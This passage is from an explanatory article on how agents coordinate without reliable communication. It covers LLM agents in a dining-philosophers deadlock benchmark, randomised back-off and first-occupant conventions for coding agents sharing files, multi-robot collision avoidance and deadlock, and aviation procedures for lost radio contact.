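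| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% | 48.1–85.5% | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 59.1–88.2% | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% | 0.146 |

Four of the five models deadlocked clearly more often than random play. GPT-5.2 may not have, since its interval overlaps heavily with random play's. The samples are too small to rank models with similar rates, such as Claude and Grok.

Random agents do well here because they rarely all do the same thing, whereas language models given the same prompt and situation often reach the same conclusion. In one game with three copies of GPT-5.2, all three saw that both forks were free and decided to take the right one first, reasoning that a consistent order would help. An order based on numbered forks does prevent deadlock, but "right first" refers to a different fork for each agent, so it produced the circular wait they were trying to avoid.

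Three of the models still ate more per step than random play, but that comparison overstates their performance because the benchmark divides the meals in each episode by the episode's length, and deadlocked episodes end early. For example, a group that eats five meals and deadlocks at step 12 scores 0.42 meals per step. If the episode continued to step 30 with the group still stuck, the rate would be 0.17.

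Smaller groups deadlocked more often. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 95% of episodes with three agents, compared with 25% with five. When the group grew from five agents to ten, Gemini's rate fell from 90% to 10% and Llama's from 76.7% to 16.7%. A likely reason is that a deadlock requires every agent to join the circle. If each agent independently took the left fork 90% of the time, the chance of all of them doing so would be 73% for three agents, 59% for five and 35% for ten.

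This does not make large teams safer in a shared repository. A deadlock at the table has to include every philosopher, but two coding agents can block each other over two files while eight others keep working.

### What prevented deadlocks

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, again in simultaneous mode.

| Condition | Episodes | Deadlock rate | 95% interval | Group meals per step |
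|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, five agents | 30 | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% | 0.146 |
| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% | 70.3–94.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 0–16.1% | 0.557 |
| Reasoning about the neighbours | 20 | 5.0% | 0.9–23.6% | 0.585 |
| Randomised timing | 20 | 0% | 0–16.1% | 0.275 |
| Fixed grab order | 20 | 0% | 0–16.1% | 0.733 |
| Ten agents | 30 | 10.0% | 3.5–25.6% | 1.111 |

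With one round of messages, Gemini's result barely changed and GPT-5.2's deadlock rate rose from 25% to 65%. Messages arrived one step late, so a neighbour received "I will grab my left fork" after the sender had already acted. GPT-5.2's agents also did what they had announced only 27% to 42% of the time, depending on the condition.

With three rounds, the agents could reply to each other's plans before anyone moved. They also needed three rounds of extra model calls before every action, and the meals per step do not account for these calls.

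The instructions for reasoning about the neighbours asked each agent to predict what its neighbours would do, and suggested waiting if everyone was likely to grab at once. The improvement may have come as much from that advice as from the predictions. Giving the agents only a memory of earlier steps left the deadlock rate at 85% to 90%.

The paper describes its symmetry-breaking prompt, listed above as randomised timing, in two inconsistent ways. Under the wording it reproduces, agents should sometimes wait a turn or two, especially early on, and act if they have waited a long time. The prompt provides no random numbers, so the model has to vary its own timing. No episode deadlocked with this prompt, but the group ate less than half as much as with the fixed order, and slightly less than under random play.

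In the fixed-order condition, even-numbered agents (0, 2 and 4) took the right fork first and odd-numbered agents (1 and 3) took the left. This produced the most meals of any five-agent condition, but the paper's fairness score was only 0.409, where 1 means equal shares. The score was low because agents 0 and 1 reach for the same first fork, as do agents 2 and 3, and the lower-numbered agent wins every tie. Working through the rule for 30 steps gives ten meals for agent 2, six each for agents 0 and 4, and none for agents 1 and 3. This split yields exactly the throughput and fairness that Hasan and BusiReddyGari report.

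A fixed ranking can therefore keep the group busy while the same agents lose every time. In a workspace where each agent has its own task, some tasks would never get done. Rotating the ranking, or giving priority to the agent that has waited longest, would avoid this.

### Too much waiting

Taking turns should make the problem easier, because each agent can see what the previous one did. In sequential mode, GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama had no recorded deadlocks, and Grok's deadlock rate fell to 25%. Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60% of episodes, about as often as in simultaneous mode. Hasan and BusiReddyGari found that the Claude agents spent about 36% of their actions waiting. Each agent had only six turns, so it lost about two of them to waiting, and a meal takes at least two successful grabs.

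Claude's 60% deadlock rate should be read with some caution because it is unclear how timeouts were treated. Its agents ate 0.078 meals per step, more than Gemini's 0.057, although Gemini's deadlock rate was zero. Still, the case illustrates how yielding can go wrong. Waiting leaves the forks to an agent's neighbours only if the agent holds none. An agent that waits while holding a fork may appear to yield, but it keeps a neighbour from eating. A coding agent that decides to wait should likewise first release any files it has claimed.

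Turn-taking is also slower. GPT-5.2's agents ate 0.115 meals per step in sequential mode and 0.446 in simultaneous mode, so if every step takes equally long, the simultaneous group eats almost four times as fast until it deadlocks. But five agents act in each simultaneous step, so sequential mode made better use of each model call, with 0.115 meals per action against 0.089 in simultaneous mode.

### Tests of newer models

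Newer models have replaced all five, and there appear to be no published benchmark results for the newer ones. Two later studies test similar problems.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, gave two copies of a Qwen3.5 model ten steps to collect eight targets without exchanging messages. In one version of the task, an agent could collect a target only if the other agent did not choose it in the same step. The prompt led each agent to work out how the pair should divide the targets. When both agents had identical descriptions and the model's temperature (which controls the randomness of its output) was zero, they succeeded in 0.7% of episodes. Labelling the agents A0 and A1 raised the success rate to 92.7%, and labelling them leader and follower raised it to 100%.

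Without labels, success never exceeded 13%, even at a higher temperature. Labels alone were not enough. Agents labelled leader and follower but given an ordinary prompt succeeded in only 40.7% of episodes, because nothing in the prompt connected the labels to a division of the work.

Differences between agents can also make it harder for them to act together. In another version of the task, both agents had to choose the same target. Agents with the ordinary prompt succeeded 96.7% of the time when they saw the targets in the same order, and never when one of them saw the list reversed. The same reversal raised their success rate at dividing targets from 40.7% to 94.7%.

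In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether models share unwritten conventions. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gain 10 points for a correct guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal without losing points by switching a light on or leaving it off, but she and Bob have not agreed what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Removing the wall guarantees 5 points and is the best choice for partners without a shared convention.

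GPT-5.2, playing Alice, removed the wall about 75% of the time. When its prompt added that Bob was an identical copy, it did so only about 5% of the time. Instead, it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. The belief that a copy would understand the signal made coordination worse.

Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2. Greater capability therefore does not reliably solve the problem. Adding a statement of general coordination principles to every agent's prompt led the agents to choose the safe option consistently.

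### Breaking a tie by chance

Identical agents need something that makes them act differently. Suppose two agents want the same file, and in each round each tries to take it with probability q. A round succeeds if exactly one of them tries. The first may try while the second waits, or the other way round, so the probability of success is

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

| Chance that each agent tries (q) | Chance that a round succeeds | Average number of rounds |
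|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | Never succeeds |

The best value is one half, which settles the matter in two rounds on average and leaves about a 3% chance that it is still unsettled after five. If both agents choose independently with the same probabilities, no prompt can raise the chance of settling it in a single round above one half. Yuan and colleagues prove more generally that if two such agents choose among K options, the chance that they choose different ones is at most 1 − 1/K, which is 7/8 for eight targets.

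An agent that always proceeds has q = 1 and one that always waits has q = 0. Both rules fail against a copy. At q = 0.9 most failed rounds are collisions, while at q = 0.1 in most of them both agents wait, so the best choice of q also depends on what each failure costs. Let a collision cost C minutes and a round in which both wait cost W minutes. The expected cost before one agent gets through is

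(r × C + W / r) / 2, where r = q / (1 − q).

The expected time lost is lowest when r = √(W/C), where it equals √(C × W). With the earlier figures for pricing.py, C is 60 and W is 20, so each agent should try with a probability of about 0.37. The expected loss is then about 35 minutes, compared with 40 at q = 0.5. If the agents check again after one minute instead of twenty, q should fall to about 0.11, and the expected loss drops to about 8 minutes. Short, frequent waits with a small chance of proceeding are therefore much better than long ones.

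### Random back-off

The right probability also depends on how many agents there are. If ten agents each try half the time, exactly one tries in only about 1% of rounds. If each tries a tenth of the time, this rises to 39%. But without coordination signals, an agent may not know how many others want the same file.

Early Ethernet networks, in which many computers shared one cable, solved this by treating collisions as evidence of crowding. When two computers transmitted at once, both detected the collision, stopped, and waited a random number of short time slots before trying again. After the first collision, each computer picked 0 or 1 slots, after the second a number from 0 to 3, and after the third a number from 0 to 7. The range kept doubling until it reached 0 to 1,023. After 16 failed attempts, the computer stopped trying and reported an error, which is a form of escalation.

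For two computers, the chance of choosing the same number is 1/2 after the first collision, 1/4 after the second and 1/8 after the third, so the chance of three ties in a row is 1/64. Raft's random election timers break ties between servers in a similar way.

Coding agents can copy this method, but a lost update may waste an hour and go unnoticed, unlike a collision on a cable, which wasted microseconds and was easy to detect. An agent should therefore make the random draw when it tries to claim a file, before editing it. It should use an ordinary random number generator, because the weak effect of temperature in Yuan and colleagues' test suggests that a model's own variation is too small to rely on.

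### The first occupant keeps

A convention can avoid the repeated rounds if it refers to a difference that both agents can see. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) studies such conventions in animals competing for a resource such as a territory. One possible convention is that the first occupant keeps the territory and the newcomer yields.

A numerical example shows why such a convention can last. Suppose an animal gains 20 points by getting the territory and loses 60 if it is beaten in a fight. Each animal is equally likely to be the occupant or the newcomer, and either is equally likely to win a fight. If both yield, each gets 10 points on average. Suppose also that all animals but one follow the convention.

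- An animal that also follows it gets 20 points as occupant and 0 as newcomer, or 10 on average.
- An animal that always fights gets 20 points as occupant. As newcomer it wins 20 half the time and loses 60 half the time, an average of −20. Its overall average is 0.
- An animal that always yields gets 10 points as occupant, because the newcomer yields too, and 0 as newcomer. Its average is 5.

Nobody gains by departing from the convention, and it works even if the occupant is not stronger and does not need the territory more. The opposite rule, under which the newcomer takes over, would also prevent fights in this model, but it would make agents in a workspace abandon half-finished work whenever another agent arrived.

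Among coding agents, the occupant is the one that found pricing.py clean and began editing it. An agent that finds unfamiliar uncommitted edits in the file is the newcomer and yields. The convention needs no messages, and the roles change from file to file, so the same agent does not always lose, as it can under a fixed ranking. The main weakness is that if an occupant crashes, every later agent will yield to its abandoned work. Giving each claim an expiry time limits that delay.

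The agents must also agree on who came first. If two of them read a clean file and each spends five minutes deciding what to write, both will consider themselves the occupant. Each should therefore create a claim file before it starts planning the edit. An operating system can be told to create a file only if no file with that name exists, so exactly one agent succeeds and the other learns immediately that it is the newcomer.

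## Robots that avoid each other without communicating

Two coding agents can settle which came first by creating a claim file. Robots on a factory or warehouse floor may have no such shared record, but they can usually measure each other's position and speed with cameras or laser sensors. These measurements are an up-to-date coordination signal, but they don't include the other robot's destination or next turn.

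A robot that stops whenever another one comes near would rarely move on a busy floor, and two robots that stopped for each other might never start again. Roboticists have therefore looked for rules that let both keep moving.

### Splitting the change of course

*Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance* (van den Berg, Guy and colleagues, 2011) proposed a rule called optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA. When two robots are on a collision course, each makes half of the smallest change that would prevent the collision. Robot A repeats the following steps many times while it moves, and robot B does the same.

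1. A works out the velocity obstacle, which is the set of relative velocities that would cause a collision within a chosen time τ. Let p be B's position as seen from A, and r the sum of the two robots' radii. A relative velocity w (A's velocity minus B's) is in the set if |p − t × w| < r for some time t between 0 and τ.
2. If the current relative velocity is in the set, A finds the smallest change, u, that would bring it to the edge.
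3. A takes on half of u. This limits A to a half-plane of velocities, meaning all those on one side of a straight line.
4. From that half-plane, A picks the velocity closest to the one that would take it straight to its goal.

If v_A and v_B are the current velocities and n is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of u, the permitted velocities v are

for A: (v − (v_A + u/2)) · n ≥ 0

for B: (v − (v_B − u/2)) · n ≤ 0.

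Suppose two forklift-sized robots each have a radius of 1.5 metres, so their centres must stay at least 3 metres apart. A is at (0, 0) and B is 5 metres to the east, at (5, 0). A moves at (1, 0.5) metres per second and B moves west at (−1, 0). A's velocity relative to B is (2, 0.5), and the robots will touch in about one second.

With τ set to 5 seconds, the velocity obstacle is a wedge pointing towards B, with a rounded tip. The nearest point on its edge is (1.52, 1.14), so u is (−0.48, 0.64). If each robot makes exactly half of this change, A's velocity becomes (0.76, 0.82) and B's becomes (−0.76, −0.32), so both turn slightly left. The table shows how close the centres would come if the robots then kept these velocities.

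| What the robots do | Closest distance between centres |
|---|---|
| Neither changes course | 1.21 m (collision) |
| Each makes half the change | 3.00 m (they just pass) |
| Only A makes its half | 2.11 m (collision) |
| A stops and B makes its half | 1.94 m (collision) |
| Each makes the whole change | 4.32 m (more room than they need) |

The robots can also make other changes. With these numbers, A may choose any velocity (x, y) for which −0.6x + 0.8y is at least 0.2, and B may choose any velocity for which the same expression is at most 0.2. These velocities lie on opposite sides of the same line, so any pair of permitted velocities is safe, and neither robot needs to know the other's choice.

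Stopping is not always permitted. A cannot stop, because standing still gives 0, which is below 0.2, but B can, because 0 is on its side of the line. An agent that yields by waiting can therefore still cause a collision if the other agent is relying on it to move.

The last row of the table shows why the robots split the change. If each made the whole change, they would pass with room to spare. At the next calculation, each would calculate that its original velocity was safe given the other's new one. Both would return to their original courses, detect that they were about to collide, and swerve again. This is a livelock, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction.

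With several neighbours, a robot has one half-plane for each and chooses a velocity that lies in all of them. In a tight crowd there may be no such velocity. ORCA then picks the velocity that breaks the limits by the smallest amount, and can no longer guarantee that the robots won't collide.

### If the other robot follows a different rule

ORCA needs no messages because it assumes the other robot is also running ORCA. Koirala and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, list this "reciprocal compliance" among the method's strong assumptions. If robot B holds its course, A's half of the change leaves the centres 0.89 metres too close.

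A can correct further at the next calculation, when it finds that a change of 0.4 metres per second is still needed. It makes half of that change, then half of what remains. If the robots hardly moved between calculations, A would soon have made nearly the whole change alone. But in the example it has about a second, and a heavy vehicle may not be able to turn that quickly. Repeating the calculation also doesn't help if B keeps swerving into A's path.

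People do not follow ORCA either. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tried a closely related earlier method, reciprocal velocity obstacles, on a robot in a university cafeteria. The robot behaved erratically and sometimes failed to react to a single person walking straight at it. They blamed both noisy tracking of people and the method's assumption that everyone chooses velocities in the prescribed way. Changing the settings did not help enough, and they left the method out of their main experiment.

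### The freezing robot

A more cautious robot would predict where everyone is going and take only a path that is very likely to stay clear. In a dense crowd, this can lead to what *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) calls the freezing robot problem. The planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres.

Growing uncertainty about where people will be can leave a robot little floor that it can count on being clear. Suppose a robot knows a person's position to within 0.2 metres, and the possible error grows by 0.5 metres per second. Three seconds ahead, the person could be anywhere in a circle 3.4 metres across. With ten people in a room, the circles overlap and cover most of the floor.

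Trautman and Krause (2010) argued in *Unfreezing the Robot* that uncertainty about where people will go has little to do with the problem. If two people walk side by side towards a robot 0.6 metres wide, with a gap of 0.5 metres between them, even a perfect forecast of the paths they would take in an empty room leaves the robot no way through. The people would probably each move over a little, but a robot that ignores this will freeze however well it predicts each person separately.

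Trautman and colleagues tested a planner that accounts for people making room for the robot. It considers the paths of the robot and the people together, and treats any combination in which two of them come too close as unlikely. The robot then follows its own path from the most likely combination. This path often leads through a gap that does not exist yet but that people can be expected to open.

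The researchers completed 488 lunchtime runs in the cafeteria over about three months. The robot, which was shaped roughly like a human torso and wore a sun hat, had to travel 6 metres in each run. An operator stopped it if it came within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other. The researchers counted those runs as unsafe.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for crowd density |
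|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Expects people to make room | 89 | 28% | about 42% |
| Expects people to make room and predicts their destinations | 108 | 19% | about 32% |

The unadjusted figures make the two cooperative planners look better than they were, because more of their runs took place in thin crowds. To correct for this, the last column applies their results at each density to the mix of densities that the first planner faced. This adjustment relies on only a few runs in the densest crowds, but it suggests that the best planner halved the number of unsafe runs rather than cutting it by two thirds. Above 0.8 people per square metre, when people stood almost shoulder to shoulder, all three planners regularly failed.

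When the first planner found no safe way through the middle of the room, it usually crept along the walls rather than stopping. It could not steer precisely enough to do that safely, so its excessive caution made it less safe as well as slower.

A fourth planner drove straight towards the goal at the highest speed it judged safe, and stopped if it judged no speed safe. It never had an unsafe run, but it made no progress at densities above 0.55 people per square metre. Trautman and colleagues noticed that people found a stationary robot hard to interpret, since it could have been switched off or waiting for them. The cooperative robot turned on the spot while it looked for a way through, which made its intention easier to read.

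Freezing is still a problem in recent work. *HiCrowd* (2026) reduces it by having the robot follow groups of people already walking in a suitable direction.

### Deadlock in symmetric positions

Robots can also block each other when there is plenty of space. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, studied robots that head straight for their goals unless a safety rule intervenes. The rule limits how fast two robots may approach each other, and each robot is responsible for half of the limit. If d is the distance between them, D the smallest distance allowed and γ a setting for how cautious the robots are, each may approach the other at no more than

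γ × (d² − D²) / (4 × d).

If D = 1 metre and γ = 1 per second, the limit is 0.94 metres per second when the robots are 4 metres apart, 0.38 at 2 metres, 0.05 at 1.1 metres and zero at 1 metre.

Suppose two robots face each other, and each robot's goal is directly behind the other robot. Both drive forward, slow down and stop a metre apart. Going forward would break the safety rule, and the calculation never produces a sideways movement. Grover and colleagues proved that this always happens from such a starting position, even if one robot normally drives faster than the other. A difference between agents breaks a deadlock only if it affects the decision that is blocking them.

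They also proved that three identical robots deadlock if they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and each has to reach the point directly opposite.

With two real robots, sensor noise made exact symmetry so hard to achieve that the researchers had to place the robots in a deadlock to test their solution. Three real robots, however, got stuck during the experiments, and someone had to intervene.

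A small random push can free the robots, but they then go back to following the rule that trapped them and may get stuck again. Grover and colleagues use a fixed manoeuvre instead. When a robot has almost stopped and is not at its goal, it starts to circle the other robot at the minimum distance. Once the two have changed places, each has a clear path and drives straight to its goal. Grover and colleagues proved that the robots cannot fall back into the deadlock, and tested the manoeuvre on two and three real robots.

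Both robots have to circle in the same direction. A keep-right rule achieves this without a message, because two robots that face each other and each turn right go to opposite sides. Among the dining philosophers, "right first" instead left every agent waiting for its neighbour. The wording of such a rule matters, because if four robots reach a crossing from four sides and each gives way to the one on its right, none of them moves.

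Fixed traffic rules of this sort have drawbacks. The survey *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025) notes that the right-hand rule resolves deadlocks but can treat robots unfairly and lead to longer routes. *LiveNet* (2024) says that such rules often fail when the other agents are unpredictable and may not cooperate. The rules also can't resolve an encounter in a corridor only one robot wide, because one of the robots has to back out.

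### Keeping the order when the timing is out of date

Many warehouses avoid these encounters by planning all routes centrally. The planner calculates where each robot should be at each moment so that no two are in the same place at once. The plan becomes less accurate as soon as a robot moves more slowly than expected, perhaps because it is carrying a heavy shelf or its battery is low.

In *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses*, Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues (2019) kept the plan's order but ignored its timing. The floor is a grid of cells. If the plan sends robot 1 through a cell before robot 2, robot 2 may enter only after robot 1 has left, however long that takes.

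Suppose that three robots have to pass the same crossing and each needs two seconds to do so. Robot 1 arrives three seconds late.

| Robot | Planned time in the crossing | If each follows the clock | If they keep the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10–12 s | 13–15 s | 13–15 s |
| 2 | 12–14 s | 12–14 s | 15–17 s |
| 3 | 14–16 s | 14–16 s | 17–19 s |

If the others keep to their planned times, robot 1 drives into the crossing at 13 seconds while robot 2 is still there. If they keep to the planned order instead, robots 2 and 3 each wait three seconds and no robots collide. The planned times were wrong, but the order was still usable because it does not depend on how fast the robots drive.

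The method needs some communication. Each robot reports when it has finished an action, and a central program then releases the actions that were waiting for that action to finish. A lost report would leave the next robot waiting but would not cause a collision.

Some plans fail if each robot must wait until the cell ahead is empty. For example, four robots in a square of four cells could all move one cell clockwise at the same instant, but under this rule none can start. Hönig and colleagues look for such circular waits before the robots set off.

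They tested the method in a simulated warehouse with 50 robots, 600 shelves and 8 stations where people pick items from the shelves. There were no collisions, and the stations were in use 24% of the time over 500 seconds. With a simpler scheme that made all the robots wait for the slowest one after every step, the figure was 9%. A second test combined six real robots with six simulated ones. The researchers slowed one robot down and put an unexpected virtual obstacle in the way, and again there were no collisions.

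Hönig and colleagues assume that every robot eventually finishes its action. If robot 1 breaks down before the crossing, robots 2 and 3 wait for it indefinitely, like an agent waiting for a lock whose holder has crashed. Even if robot 1 is only 20 seconds late, the three robots lose a total of 60 seconds, although robots 2 and 3 could have passed on time. *A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution Schedule* (2020) addresses such delays by recalculating the order when robots fall behind. All the robots concerned must then switch to the new order, which again requires working communication.

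### Experiments with late and lost messages

Information that is slightly out of date may do no harm until its age passes a threshold. *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (2026) simulated swarms in which robots updated their information about their surroundings only at intervals. With intervals of up to 125 milliseconds, no robots collided in 250 runs. At 250 milliseconds, 7% of the robots collided in swarms of 25, 48% in swarms of 50 and 95% in swarms of 100. The robots' speed helps to explain these collisions. At an interval of 200 milliseconds, robots in the largest swarm approached each other at about 5.1 metres per second, so two of them could get a metre closer between updates.

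Old messages can also mislead robots that are trying to agree on a plan. *Delay-Aware Distributed Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (Tajbakhsh, Saravanos and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard method gives old and new information the same weight, so the robots treat an outdated message as a genuine disagreement and keep adjusting their plans to resolve it. The paper's version gives older messages less weight.

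Robots can sometimes tolerate losing most of their messages. In the simulations of *Decentralized Multi-Robot Relative Navigation in Unknown, Structurally Constrained Environments under Limited Communication* (2025), robots exchanged maps of the routes they had found. They took only 12% longer when 20% of their messages arrived than when all of them did, because an occasional update was enough for planning a route.

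Koirala and Campbell studied a task that depends more on messages. Simulated robots had to cross each other's paths to reach their goals, and each could observe only its nearest neighbour. When messages stopped, the robots continued with the last plan and could adjust it to what they observed. In the examples shown, four robots still reached their goals when messages were unavailable 75% of the time, but only one did when they were unavailable 95% of the time.

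With full communication, 97% of the robots in groups of four arrived without a collision. This fell to 80% when two of the four ignored everyone else. With no messages at all, the rate was 31% for a version of the same system and 62% for a simpler program. A system built around messages may therefore be a worse default than a simpler one when messages are unavailable.

Robots designed to work without messages can do well. In *Heave-Ho* (2026), teams of humanoid robots, some with a human member, carried tables and boxes through doorways, round corners and up stairs. The robots sent each other nothing over a network, and the teams succeeded in 92 of 100 attempts. However, teammates were all working on the same job, so they did not have to guess each other's goals.

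Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss*, combined proceeding and yielding. They divided up to 100 simulated warehouse robots into four groups, each with its own coordinator, and randomly dropped messages between the groups. If a message is missing, the coordinator predicts its contents from earlier ones. It then identifies every cell the other groups' robots could reach in one step and looks for moves that avoid those cells. If it finds none within a limited search, every robot in its group waits one step.

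With 20% of messages lost, the robots had no collisions in 100 test episodes at each of five team sizes, and the safety check changed fewer than 8% of their moves. The tests also covered losses of 40% and 60%, but for these the paper reports only how many robots reached their goals, not how many collided. The safety check depends on correctly predicting where the other robots are now, which probably gets harder as more messages are lost.

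Losing messages also affects how far ahead robots should commit. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, Lott and Honary (2026) simulated four robots dividing up ten places to visit. Each robot could reserve between one and twelve places in advance. With one bidding method and no lost messages, the team's total travel fell from 81 steps when robots reserved one place at a time to 66 when they could reserve any number.

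When a quarter of the messages were lost, the advantage of long lists disappeared. The team needed about 97 steps with one reservation per robot, 94 with two and 108 with no effective limit. This was probably because robots with long lists missed messages telling them to drop a place, so two robots set off for the same one. A second bidding method showed the same pattern. In a third method, each robot also made its own prediction of what the whole team would do, and long lists remained better despite the lost messages.

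## Aircraft without radio contact and robotaxis at dark traffic lights

A warehouse robot that misses a message can usually wait a step, but a plane cannot stop in mid-air, and in cloud its pilot cannot see nearby aircraft. Aviation regulators therefore specify in advance what a pilot must do when the radio fails. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also had a default for traffic lights that lose power, but its cars sometimes sent a request for human confirmation first. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, too many cars sent these requests at once.

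### The rule for a silent aircraft

Under instrument flight rules, pilots may fly in cloud because air traffic controllers keep the aircraft apart. Controllers give each pilot a clearance that sets a route and altitude, and they update it by radio. Section 91.185 of the US aviation regulations covers the loss of two-way radio contact (eCFR, *IFR operations*).

If the weather allows visual flight, either when the radio fails or later on, the pilot must continue by sight and land as soon as practicable. Otherwise the pilot follows these instructions:

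- **Route.** Fly the route in the last clearance. If controllers were temporarily steering the aircraft, go directly to the point or route they were steering it towards. If they had assigned no route, fly the one they said to expect, or failing that the one in the flight plan.
- **Altitude.** On each stretch, fly at the highest of three altitudes: the one assigned, the one controllers said to expect, and the minimum for instrument flight on that stretch.
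- **Time.** Start the descent towards the airport at the time controllers gave for the next clearance. If they gave none, start at the arrival time calculated from the flight plan.

For example, a small cargo plane takes off at 10:00 with a planned flying time of 90 minutes. Its clearance runs through points B and C to D, where the approach to the destination airport begins. Controllers have assigned 7,000 feet and told the pilot to expect 9,000. They have also turned the plane off its route to make room for other traffic and told the pilot to rejoin at B. The radio fails at 10:20, while the plane is in cloud.

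The pilot flies straight to B and then through C to D, at these altitudes:

| Stretch | Assigned | Expected | Minimum | Altitude to fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To B | 7,000 ft | 9,000 ft | 4,000 ft | 9,000 ft |
| B to C, over mountains | 7,000 ft | 9,000 ft | 11,000 ft | 11,000 ft |
| C to D | 7,000 ft | 9,000 ft | 5,000 ft | 9,000 ft |

A tailwind brings the plane to D at 11:20. The planned arrival time is 11:30, so the pilot circles for ten minutes before descending. If the plane had come out of the cloud at 10:50 and stayed clear of it, the pilot would have landed by sight at a suitable airport instead.

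### Why controllers can work around it

The last clearance is a stale signal, since controllers might have changed it at 10:25 if they could. It remains useful because both sides know the pilot will keep following it. The controllers have the same clearance, flight plan and rule as the pilot, so they can work out that the plane will climb to 11,000 feet at B and leave D at 11:30. The US aviation regulator's manual for pilots, the FAA's *Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, confirms that controllers assume the pilot is following section 91.185.

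A pilot who loses radio contact continues the flight, and other traffic yields. The FAA's *Control Actions*, part of the rulebook for air traffic controllers, requires them to hold back other aircraft flying under instrument rules that an overdue or unreported aircraft could affect, unless they can keep the aircraft apart by radar. The restriction lasts for 30 minutes after a reference time, such as the estimated arrival. If the estimated arrival is 11:30, other traffic may have to wait until noon, and the airport's runway lights must be on from 11:00.

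Some communication may still be possible. The pilot can set the transponder, a device that replies to radar, to code 7600, which means radio failure. Controllers can try other frequencies, including the voice channels of navigation beacons. A pilot who can hear them but not speak can answer by making a turn or changing the transponder's reply. If controllers do not restore contact within five minutes, they must treat the flight as suspicious and report it to a supervisor.

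The FAA states in its manual that no set of rules could cover every radio failure. It expects pilots to use their judgement in situations the rules don't cover, and it allows them to depart from the rules in an emergency.

### When the ground station fails

Clearing the way is practical for one aircraft, but the failure of the radar and radios serving Newark airport in April 2025 affected dozens. The airline pilot Chip Wright was flying there from Houston at the time. His airline told the crew to divert to Indianapolis, then less than a minute later to continue to Newark, and then to divert after all.

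Wright argues in *The problem with lost com procedures*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, that the FAA wrote its procedure for a single plane with a broken radio. If a whole air traffic control facility goes silent, several aircraft may be due at the same point at the same time, and pilots who follow the rule correctly would all arrive there together. The rule sets each plane's behaviour separately and relies on controllers to resolve conflicts, which they cannot do without radio contact.

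Wright also points out that the procedure does not define how long a silence must last before it counts as a failure. A few quiet seconds are normal when a controller is busy on another frequency. Near large airports, controllers rarely let planes fly the filed route all the way to the runway, so pilots who lose contact may have to fall back on a route that nobody normally flies. The FAA was working with airlines and pilots' unions on a procedure for failures on the ground.

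### Uncrewed aircraft that lose their control link

An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to apply the rule, so its operator programs the response in advance. *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures* (Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues) describes the usual steps for large aircraft that share airspace with ordinary traffic.

1. The link to the remote pilot gets worse. The aircraft waits before treating it as lost, so that a brief dropout does not trigger the procedure. A working paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) suggested 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport, and four minutes elsewhere.
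2. The transponder switches to code 7400, which means that nobody is controlling the aircraft.
3. For a set period, the aircraft generally continues on its current route. This gives controllers time to notice the code and move other traffic.
4. It then follows a programmed route, which may lead to its destination, another airport or a point where it circles.
5. If the link returns, the remote pilot and controllers agree on how the aircraft should rejoin its normal plan.

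Code 7400 is not yet universal. The FAA's *UAS Lost Link* (2016) warned controllers that some uncrewed aircraft would still send 7600. Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400* reports that the UK is joining the US in using the new code but that ICAO has not adopted it worldwide.

The standards bodies built these procedures on the radio-failure rules to make the aircraft predictable. Sakakeeny and colleagues tested how much disruption a predictable aircraft would cause. They simulated 99 flights by small cargo planes into Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas, and added recordings of about 4,700 real flights from one day in January 2022. The recorded planes could not react, so the researchers counted how many came too close to each simulated plane, as a rough measure of how many planes the controllers or other pilots would have had to move.

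In this table, "too close" means within 3 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Each figure is the median of 11 flights.

| Departure airport | Conflicts on the normal route | Conflicts on the lost-link route |
|---|---|---|
| Lubbock | 3 | 3 |
| Austin | 2 | 3 |
| Little Rock | 3 | 3 |
| Shreveport | 5 | 6 |
| Shreveport, with a detour around busy airspace | not applicable | 3 |

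The standard lost-link route from Shreveport went directly over Dallas-Fort Worth International. Controllers would have known exactly where the plane was going, but they would have had to clear a path through some of their densest traffic. A detour halved the number of conflicts and was just as predictable, so an operator choosing a default route in advance can also choose one that disrupts less traffic. The number of conflicts also depended heavily on timing. In the most extreme case, it ranged from zero to eight for flights on the same route at different times.

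### The San Francisco power cut

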